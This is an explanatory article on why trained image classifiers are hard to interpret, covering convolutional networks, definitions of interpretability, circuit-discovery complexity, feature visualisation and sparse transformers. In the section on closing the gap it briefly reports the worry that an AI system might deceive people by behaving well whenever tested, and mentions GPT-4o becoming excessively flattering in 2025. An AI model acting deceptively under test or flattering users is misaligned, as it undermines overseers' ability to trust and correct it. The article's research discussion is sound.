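# Why trained neural networks are hard to explain, and what is known about the features image classifiers learn

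## What is a trained image classifier, and what would count as explaining one?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture a label, such as "leopard" or "cherry". Since 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets those numbers by reducing the network's errors on a large collection of labelled pictures. The finished program works well, but its makers can explain only part of what it does. Interpretability is the attempt to explain such programs, and its researchers have studied image classifiers longer and in more detail than any other networks.

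### How does a network get from pixels to a label?

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the brightness of red, green and blue, so a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high comes to 150,528 numbers. Older vision systems converted these numbers into quantities that engineers had designed by hand, and learned only how to sort the results into classes. A neural network starts from the pixels almost as they are. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest on the ImageNet picture collection, and reports little more preparation than resizing and cropping the pictures and subtracting an average value from each pixel.

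The basic unit of the network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and puts the total through a simple function. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, write this as

$$h_j = F\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_{ij}$ the weights, $b_j$ the bias and $F$ the function. The output $h_j$ is the neuron's activation. In AlexNet and many later vision networks $F$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is just $F(x) = \max(0, x)$: it leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some such bend, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum and depth would add nothing. The particular choice of ReLU had a practical motive. On a small test network, Krizhevsky and colleagues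 found that it cut the training needed to reach a given error rate to about a sixth of what an older, S-shaped function required.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on pixels, the second on the activations of the first, and so on. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every output of the previous layer, which requires an excessive number of weights for images. A convolutional network instead slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image, computing the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter's output is a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. The Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) give an example in which ten 5×5 filters applied to a 32×32 colour image use 760 weights and biases to produce 10,240 outputs. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and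 outputs would need more than 31 million weights.

People who study convolutional networks usually treat a filter and its whole map as one neuron, also called a channel, because the filter is one detector applied at every position. Krizhevsky and colleagues counted each position separately, so they reported 650,000 neurons for AlexNet, although its first layer has only 96 filters.

### A filter worked by hand

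For example, a 3×3 filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. We can slide it over two 5×5 patches of grey pixels. The first patch is dark (2) on the left and bright (8) on the right, and the second is bright all over. The filter fits in nine positions inside each patch, so each output is a 3×3 grid.

```
patch with an edge      filter         output
  2 2 2 8 8            -1  0  1        0 18 18
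  2 2 2 8 8            -1  0  1        0 18 18
  2 2 2 8 8            -1  0  1        0 18 18
  2 2 2 8 8
  2 2 2 8 8

uniform patch           filter         output
  8 8 8 8 8            -1  0  1        0  0  0
  8 8 8 8 8            -1  0  1        0  0  0
  8 8 8 8 8            -1  0  1        0  0  0
  8 8 8 8 8
  8 8 8 8 8
```

At the top left of the first patch, the filter covers only 2s, so the sum is 3 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 0. One step to the right, its right column covers 8s and its left column still covers 2s, so the sum is 3 × 8 − 3 × 2 = 18. On the uniform patch, the two columns cancel everywhere, however bright the patch is. The filter therefore measures a change in brightness from left to right.

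ReLU and the bias turn this measurement into a detector. If the bright side is on the left, the sum is −18 and ReLU makes it zero, so the neuron responds only to edges that are bright on the right. A bias of −10 sets a threshold. The edge above now gives 18 − 10 = 8, but a faint edge from 2 to 4 gives 6 − 10 = −4, which ReLU also makes zero.

Engineers used to design filters like this one by hand. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the example of the Sobel-Feldman operators, a pair of edge filters, and adds that most filters are now learned in training.

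### From edges to class scores

The output of a 3×3 filter in the first layer depends on a 3×3 block of pixels. In the second layer, it depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer activations, and therefore on a 5×5 block of pixels. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect its activation. Li and colleagues give its width as $1 + L(K-1)$ pixels after $L$ layers of $K \times K$ filters, moved one step at a time. A network of 3×3 filters would therefore need 112 layers before one neuron could depend on the full width of a 224-pixel picture. Designers avoid this by shrinking the maps along the way. Max pooling, for instance, commonly keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block, which halves the width and height and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts in position.

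The last layer produces one number per class, the class score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives "leopard" a score of 2, "cat" 1 and "bus" 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training needs a measure of how wrong this is, called the loss. The usual one for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the picture does show a leopard, the loss is 0.41. If it shows a bus, the loss is 2.41. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

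$$w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. The method works because the entire network is a "single differentiable score function" from pixels to class scores (course notes for Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*).

Krizhevsky and colleagues started AlexNet from small random weights and adjusted them after every batch of 128 pictures, using the basic rule with some refinements. They went through the training set about 90 times, adjusting each weight close to 900,000 times. This took five to six days on two graphics processors.

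### What do people choose, and what does training find?

People choose the architecture (how many layers, how many filters, how they connect), the training pictures and their labels, the loss, and the training procedure, which then sets the weights.

AlexNet's designers decided that its first layer would have 96 filters, each 11×11 pixels, moving four pixels at a time, but training determined what the filters would detect. The layer's 34,848 weights started as random values and became detectors for stripes of particular orientations and spacings, and for blobs of colour. The designers' choices still affected what the filters learned, sometimes by accident. The designers split the network across two graphics processors because one had too little memory, and they connected the halves only at certain layers. In every training run, the first-layer filters on one processor became largely insensitive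 to colour, while those on the other became largely specific to it.

Many vision researchers once saw this division of labour as a fault in neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because a system that took all its knowledge from training data gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They reply that, for complicated tasks, "learning beats programming" given enough data and computation. AlexNet's accuracy supported their claim, but Hadji and Wildes still find insight lacking. They ask what exactly the filters have learned and why some architectures work better than others.

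AlexNet and InceptionV1 are two of the three architectures that matter most for what follows. AlexNet has eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters (weights and biases together). Its contest entry averaged the predictions of seven networks and left the right label out of its five best guesses on 15.3% of test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. InceptionV1, which Google entered in 2014 under the name GoogLeNet, has 22 layers but a twelfth as many parameters, and most of its layers run filters of several sizes side by side. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) report an error rate of 6.67% on the same measure for seven networks together, and 10.07% for a single network run once on each picture. They also caution that the principles behind the design may not be the reason for its success.

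The vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), omits most of the built-in structure of convolutional networks. It cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, and lets every patch exchange information with every other through an operation called attention, so even the first layer can combine distant parts of the image. Because the design builds in less knowledge about images, the network has to learn more from data. When trained only on the standard ImageNet set, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. After training on about 300 million pictures, the largest one's top guess was the correct ImageNet class 88.55% of the time.

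### What could an explanation deliver?

Someone who asks why the edge neuron with its bias of −10 outputs 8 at some spot in a photograph could want to know **which pixels mattered**. The left and right columns of the 3×3 block affect the output, with opposite signs, and the middle column has no effect. For a whole network, the common tool is a saliency map, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change a class score.

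Or they could want to know **what the neuron responds to** in general, and "vertical edges, dark on the left" would satisfy them. Such labels are harder to find for neurons deeper in a network. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes two methods. Feature visualisation constructs an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, and network dissection matches neurons with named human concepts. But a label leaves things out. The edge neuron also outputs 8 at the left side of a thin bright line, and it outputs 2 on a sharp diagonal edge. Some neurons in real networks respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated, so no short label fits those neurons.

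An account of **how the weights compute the response** would have revealed the thin line and the diagonal without any tests, because both follow from the nine weights and the bias. Those weights apply directly to pixels, but ten layers up, a neuron's weights apply to the activations of other neurons. An account of that neuron's response is only as good as the accounts of all the neurons feeding into it.

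Finally, someone might want **a prediction of behaviour on new inputs**. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to call everything orange a basketball and still score well on test pictures from the same source. A useful explanation would let someone predict that it will fail on a traffic cone. A saliency map might not, since it could highlight the ball whether the network relied on colour or on shape. The weights determine what the classifier will do, but nobody can work that out by reading through them. Someone who had tried the classifier on many orange objects could predict the failure well without knowing the weights.

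### Why one word covers different goals

Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the term interpretability "has no formal technical meaning". Papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and when he compared their reasons and methods, he found that the word covered several distinct ideas. He sorted the methods into two broad families. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post hoc explanation extracts other useful information from a finished model and need not reveal how it works.

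Transparency can mean three things. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. InceptionV1 is not, because its designers budgeted about 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per picture, and a person doing one a second without a break would need more than 47 years. A model is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This sense is the closest to an account of how the weights compute a response, and a network nobody could simulate might still be decomposable. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a single weighted sum, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. There was no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

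Saliency maps and pictures of what a neuron responds to are post hoc methods, and Lipton is wary of both. The revised version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that a saliency map is valid only locally, so changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. It also notes that visualisations lacked any rigorous standard of correctness. An explanation that people find plausible can be wrong, and tuning a method to please its audience may make it better at misleading them. Lipton asks anyone who offers a post hoc explanation to state its objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

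He treats prediction differently, as one of the reasons for wanting an explanation. In his example, a model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The pattern was real in the records, but if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

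Lipton also argues that simple models are not always easy to explain. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no easier to understand as a whole than a small neural network, and the weight it gives to flu vaccination can switch from positive to negative depending on whether the patient's age is also an input. Human decisions are no easier to explain by these standards. People give reasons for their decisions, but different processes may produce the reasons and the decisions, and nobody can check the reasons in any detail against the workings of the brain. A trained network can at least be inspected, because every weight is stored and a computer can record every activation for any picture.

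## Why is it easier to train a network than to explain it?

Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a trained network, but this has not produced much understanding. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what those lines do. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt they understood how it tells a cat from a dog. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this gap, some stronger than others.

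### Training has a score and explanation has none

Gradient descent lowers the loss automatically. An engineer can add layers to a network, retrain it and check whether the loss is lower, without knowing why the loss changed.

No comparable number measures how good an explanation is, and people want explanations for different purposes. Making an explanation shorter, for instance, can make it less accurate on new pictures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

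Gradient descent can also search for explanations if researchers choose a score for it to optimise. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the smallest part of a language model that could still do a given task. They attached an on-off switch to each component and trained the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of components left on. The search needs no human insight, but people still have to decide which score would count as understanding. Gao and colleagues concede that the size of a circuit does not fully capture what people mean by interpretability, and a small circuit can still be baffling.

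### Nobody designed the mechanism

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant. The grower sets the conditions but does not choose the structure that results. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, was built differently. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the meaning of every number in it because they had put each one there for a purpose.

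Nobody designed the trained network, so there is no documentation to consult. But nobody designed the heart either, and biologists can explain how it pumps blood. To encourage his colleagues, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Networks are indeed easier to access than organisms, but people built only the architecture and the training procedure.

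Designers also tend to give each part one job, so that they can test and repair it. Training does not require this separation, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. One possible result is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

### How long would it take to look at everything?

Suppose a person needs one hour to work out what a neuron responds to. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, counting each filter once, so the job would take five years at 2,000 working hours a year. Explaining its weights, of which there are about five million, would take 2,500 years at an hour each.

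Language models are larger. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in the fully connected part of each. At an hour each, studying all 458,752 neurons would take 229 years. The largest model in the same family has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, which would take about 3,350 years. Many researchers now count features spread over several neurons instead of individual neurons. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million such features in one medium-sized model, and he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion. At the same rate, 30 million features would take 15,000 years to study and a billion would take 500,000.

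These sums make the problem look worse than it is. A hundred people could examine InceptionV1's neurons in two and a half weeks, and Anthropic already uses AI to describe the features it finds, although people still have to check the descriptions. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have had similar trouble with a machine of only 3,510 parts.

### A test on a machine that people already understand

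The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, reconstructed its wiring and written a simulator accurate enough to run video games. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) could therefore record the state of every transistor and disable any of them, the same kind of access that people have to a neural network. They also knew what a correct explanation looks like, because engineering students learn how such a chip reads instructions and moves numbers between its registers and its adder, and how logic gates made of transistors carry out each step. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to see whether the methods would recover this explanation.

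"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game, but a careless researcher might conclude from these results that some are specific to Donkey Kong.

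Recording what transistors respond to was also misleading. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording present had a direct role in setting brightness. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing memory, but the matches revealed little about how the chip processes information.

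People who study neural networks also disable parts and record what the parts respond to, so the result is a warning for them, but it does not prove that these methods must fail. In the experiment, the games only started up and nobody played them. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers can show a classifier any picture they like, which makes it easier to isolate one function. On the other hand, the processor has a compact explanation that the methods missed, and nobody knows whether an image classifier has one.

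### Several explanations can fit the same network

A network may also have more than one correct explanation. For example, this small network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,a+b-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2$ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
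| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that $h_1$ counts the ones, $h_2$ detects that both inputs are 1, and the network subtracts twice $h_2$ from $h_1$. Another is that $h_1 - h_2$ detects that at least one input is 1, $h_2$ detects that both are, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. Both explanations give the right output for all four inputs and correctly predict what happens when someone overwrites $h_1$ and $h_2$ by hand, so no experiment on this network can decide between them.

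Either account works for predicting or controlling the output, but they imply different answers to whether the network represents the idea "at least one". A rule of preferring explanations in terms of single neurons would settle this case, but it is hard to defend if real networks spread their features over many neurons.

### Some searches are intractable

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is for a computer to find a circuit. In one version of the problem, the computer receives a fully connected network $M$, an input $x$ and a size limit $u$. It must find a set $C$ of neurons that produces the network's output without help from the rest,

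$$C(x) = M(x), \qquad |C| \le u,$$

or report that no such set exists. Checking a single candidate is quick, but 30 neurons have about a billion subsets and 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm for such problems that avoids explosive growth in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem becomes harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Keeping the network shallow does not remove the difficulty, and neither does settling for a circuit that is only close to the smallest.

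These are worst-case results. If the common belief is right, they rule out a method that is fast and correct for every possible network, but trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the experiments so far count against it.

They also found easier questions that are still worth asking. A computer can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another. It can also quickly find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron known to be essential. One way is to remove neurons from the whole network one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before that change form such a circuit, and finding it in a network of 10,000 neurons takes at most 10,000 checks. The circuit may include many unnecessary neurons.

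Training is no easier by this standard. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding the best possible weights is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and probably harder, even for a network with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. Gradient descent can still train networks with millions of neurons because people need good weights, not necessarily the best ones.

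Computational hardness alone therefore cannot explain why training has advanced faster than explanation. The two tasks also differ in how easily people can tell whether an imperfect answer is good. An engineer can test imperfect weights by measuring the network's errors on new pictures. But an imperfect circuit may match the network on every input a researcher tries and still fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some published circuits proved less faithful than they first appeared.

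### A faithful account may be too long to hold

Lillicrap and Kording think the main obstacle to explaining a trained network is the amount of information in it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at a high level. They expect object recognition to resemble Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from anything simpler. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A system with human-like knowledge has to store thousands of such facts. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, attempts to compress ImageNet classifiers had rarely got below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed networks were unreadable.

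The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could replace the model, nobody would have needed such a large one. They add that a summary leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

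This argument is strong against any complete account that a person could hold in mind and use in place of the network, but weaker against partial accounts. No engineer remembers the whole wiring diagram of an aircraft, but engineers can look up the part they need. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, and something similar might work for networks. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this would work for brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique. They allow that someone may eventually find a useful intermediate language for networks.

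Meanwhile, they recommend studying the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which are short enough to understand. This knowledge helps people build new networks, but the owner of Lipton's basketball classifier could not work out from it alone whether that network had learned to rely on shape or colour.

### Money follows capability

A company can sell a more accurate model even if nobody understands it. If Anyone Builds It guesses that, as of early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. These rough figures come from people who want far more spending on interpretability, and nobody has tested how much faster the field would move with more money.

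Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that more than a decade of interpretability research by talented people, costing millions of dollars, has brought almost no return, and that funders should spend less on it. Potts replies that interpretability has improved models more often than critics admit. In 2013, for instance, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for examining a network's decisions to find an ImageNet classifier that beat the best results of the time. Most engineers, however, can improve a model by watching its loss, so they have little commercial reason to wait for an explanation.

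### Should researchers try to close the gap?

Amodei thinks people must be able to look inside AI systems, because a system that deceives people might behave well whenever they test it. He compares the tool he wants to an MRI scan. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on reliable scans within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set itself the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. Amodei also called for more researchers, for rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and for export controls on chips to gain time. His optimism rests on recent discoveries, and progress may not continue at the same pace. He also has a commercial interest, since he hopes that explainable models will give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

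Hendrycks and Hiscott object to trying to explain a network from its neurons upwards. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more honest. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But he and Hiscott have a good reply to the MRI comparison, which is that a real MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from cell to cell.

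Potts would rather judge interpretability claim by claim than dismiss the whole field, and he recalls that many researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He concedes that he has no example of interpretability succeeding in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company changed the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals played a part. If his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

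### Could people build networks that need less explaining?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people often don't need an opaque model. Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, interviewed her about her work on New York's power grid, where an opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. Rudin switched to simple models that the power engineers could read and correct, and these became more accurate than the opaque ones. She attributes this to noise in the data. When outcomes are partly random, the data cannot support a very complicated rule, and many different models fit about equally well, some of which are likely to be simple.

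Her examples are loans, crime and health care. Image classification is a harder case for her view, because the most accurate image classifiers since 2012 have all been large neural networks. But on her argument, researchers could still look among equally accurate networks for one that is easier to understand, or design one to be that way.

Prototype-based image classifiers compare patches of a new picture with patches from training pictures and add up the similarities to get each class score. A user can see, for instance, that a bird scored highly as a cardinal because its crest resembled the crest in a particular training photograph. This makes the last step easy to follow, but the earlier steps remain opaque. An ordinary convolutional network first converts each patch into a list of numbers, and patches count as similar when their lists are close. Explaining why two crests count as similar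 therefore still requires explaining that network.

Gao and colleagues applied their constraint to the whole network. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. The circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

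One of the circuits, which has nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention operation uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by freezing everything else in the model at its average activation, and the model still performed well. When they disabled the circuits instead, performance dropped sharply.

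Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers further evidence that the constraint works. It reports that a large fraction of the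 individual weights in sparse transformers can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. The opacity of language models is therefore partly a choice, as Rudin says, but avoiding it is far harder than it was on the power grid.

Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse networks as a guide to ordinary ones, though they do not expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a mapping between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

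## How do researchers find out what a neuron responds to, and how far can the results be trusted?

Researchers usually begin by looking for images that strongly activate a neuron, because they cannot tell directly from a deep neuron's weights what it detects. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) trace this approach to neuroscience, where researchers look for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire most.

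### Collecting the top images

The simplest method is to run the network on many pictures, record the neuron's activation on each one, and look at the pictures with the highest values. If the top nine all show dogs' faces, the neuron probably has something to do with them.

The pictures that most strongly activate a neuron do not show which part of an animal's face it responds to, because eyes, noses and fur nearly always occur together. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), and added that researchers also have to choose how many pictures to keep and work out what they have in common.

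Looking only at the pictures that produce the strongest responses can also mislead. Nine pictures are less than one in 100,000 of ImageNet's training set. The 3×3 edge neuron responds only weakly to diagonals, so its top pictures would all show vertical edges and researchers would miss the diagonals. A deeper neuron might respond weakly to something quite different from its top pictures, such as car doors. Pictures from the middle of the range of responses could reveal this. The top nine also cannot show how many dogs' faces leave the neuron inactive.

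### Constructing an image

Feature visualisation constructs an image for the neuron, so it isn't limited to the pictures in a collection. It uses backpropagation, as training does, but adjusts the image instead of the weights, moving every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the neuron's activation.

The edge neuron shows how this works. Suppose its 3×3 patch starts as a uniform grey of 5, which makes the sum before ReLU −10. The weights across each row are −1, 0 and 1, so one step of size 1 turns each row from 5, 5, 5 into 4, 5, 6, and the sum rises to −4. After a second step each row is 3, 5, 7 and the sum is 2. (The algorithm has to work with the sum before ReLU here, because the output of ReLU stays at zero for small changes and gives no direction to move in.)

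More steps would increase the contrast forever, so the search needs a limit. Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall size of the image, measured as the length of the list of its pixel values:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, and $\rho$ is the average size of the images in the collection. For a neuron in the first layer, the answer is a picture of its filter. The researchers also tried the method on neurons in the second and third layers of small networks for handwritten digits and 12×12 patches of photographs. Most of nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

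### Why the first results looked like noise

In larger networks, the same procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly. Training adjusts the network's behaviour only on photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images. In other images, many small pixel changes can add up to a large activation without forming any recognisable object. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time seem to be part of the cause, since both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They concede that nobody fully understands the effect.

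The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the objective as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(h(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $R(x)$ is larger for images that look less like photographs. One common choice, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A noisy row of pixels 2, 8, 2, 8 has a total variation of 18, while a row with one clean edge, 2, 2, 8, 8, has only 6. The penalty thus discourages noise, but it also discourages real edges, which a uniform row would avoid altogether.

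Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step. This weakens patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more, rotated them by up to five degrees, and took 2,560 steps. They also described the image as a sum of waves rather than as separate pixels, and rescaled the waves so that fine detail no longer dominated each step. A website called OpenAI Microscope later displayed such images for every neuron in several networks, according to *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024).

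A stronger remedy is to produce the image with a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. The results look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear which details come from the neuron and which from the second network.

### One neuron, several pictures

A single image can leave out much of what a neuron responds to. A neuron for the class "bell pepper" must respond to red, green and yellow peppers, and an algorithm that draws all of them at once produces a muddled image. Nguyen and colleagues took about 1,300 training pictures of a class, sorted them into ten groups by their activations near the end of the network, and averaged 15 typical pictures from each group. They then started a separate optimisation from each average. For the "grocery store" neuron, this produced images of rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network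 classified some of these images as fruit first and as a grocery store second.

Olah and colleagues optimised several images together, with a reward for differences between them. For one neuron in InceptionV1, a single image had suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Some of the varied images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. Pictures from ImageNet broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the reward can also introduce details, such as stray eyes, that have nothing to do with the neuron.

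### Automatic descriptions

Looking through pictures for every neuron takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate the interpretation. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built MILAN, which writes a short description of each neuron. For each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, they collected the 15 pictures that activated it most and marked the active regions. Three people per neuron described what its pictures had in common, and the researchers trained MILAN on the resulting 60,000 descriptions.

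The most probable description is often too general, so MILAN chooses the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of pictures, $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe them this way, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron. The setting $\lambda = 0.2$ determines how much MILAN favours unusual descriptions. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.06 for these pictures and 0.05 in general, while "text on screens" has 0.03 and 0.0001. The scores are −2.21 and −1.66, so the more specific description wins although it is half as probable.

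MILAN's descriptions of neurons in networks left out of its training scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for agreement with human descriptions, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Network Dissection, which chooses from a fixed list of concepts, scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN also described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Imperfect descriptions can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the class name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random, usually wrong names. It classified 58.8% of them correctly. They then used MILAN to find neurons that responded to text, and switching off 13 of them raised the accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

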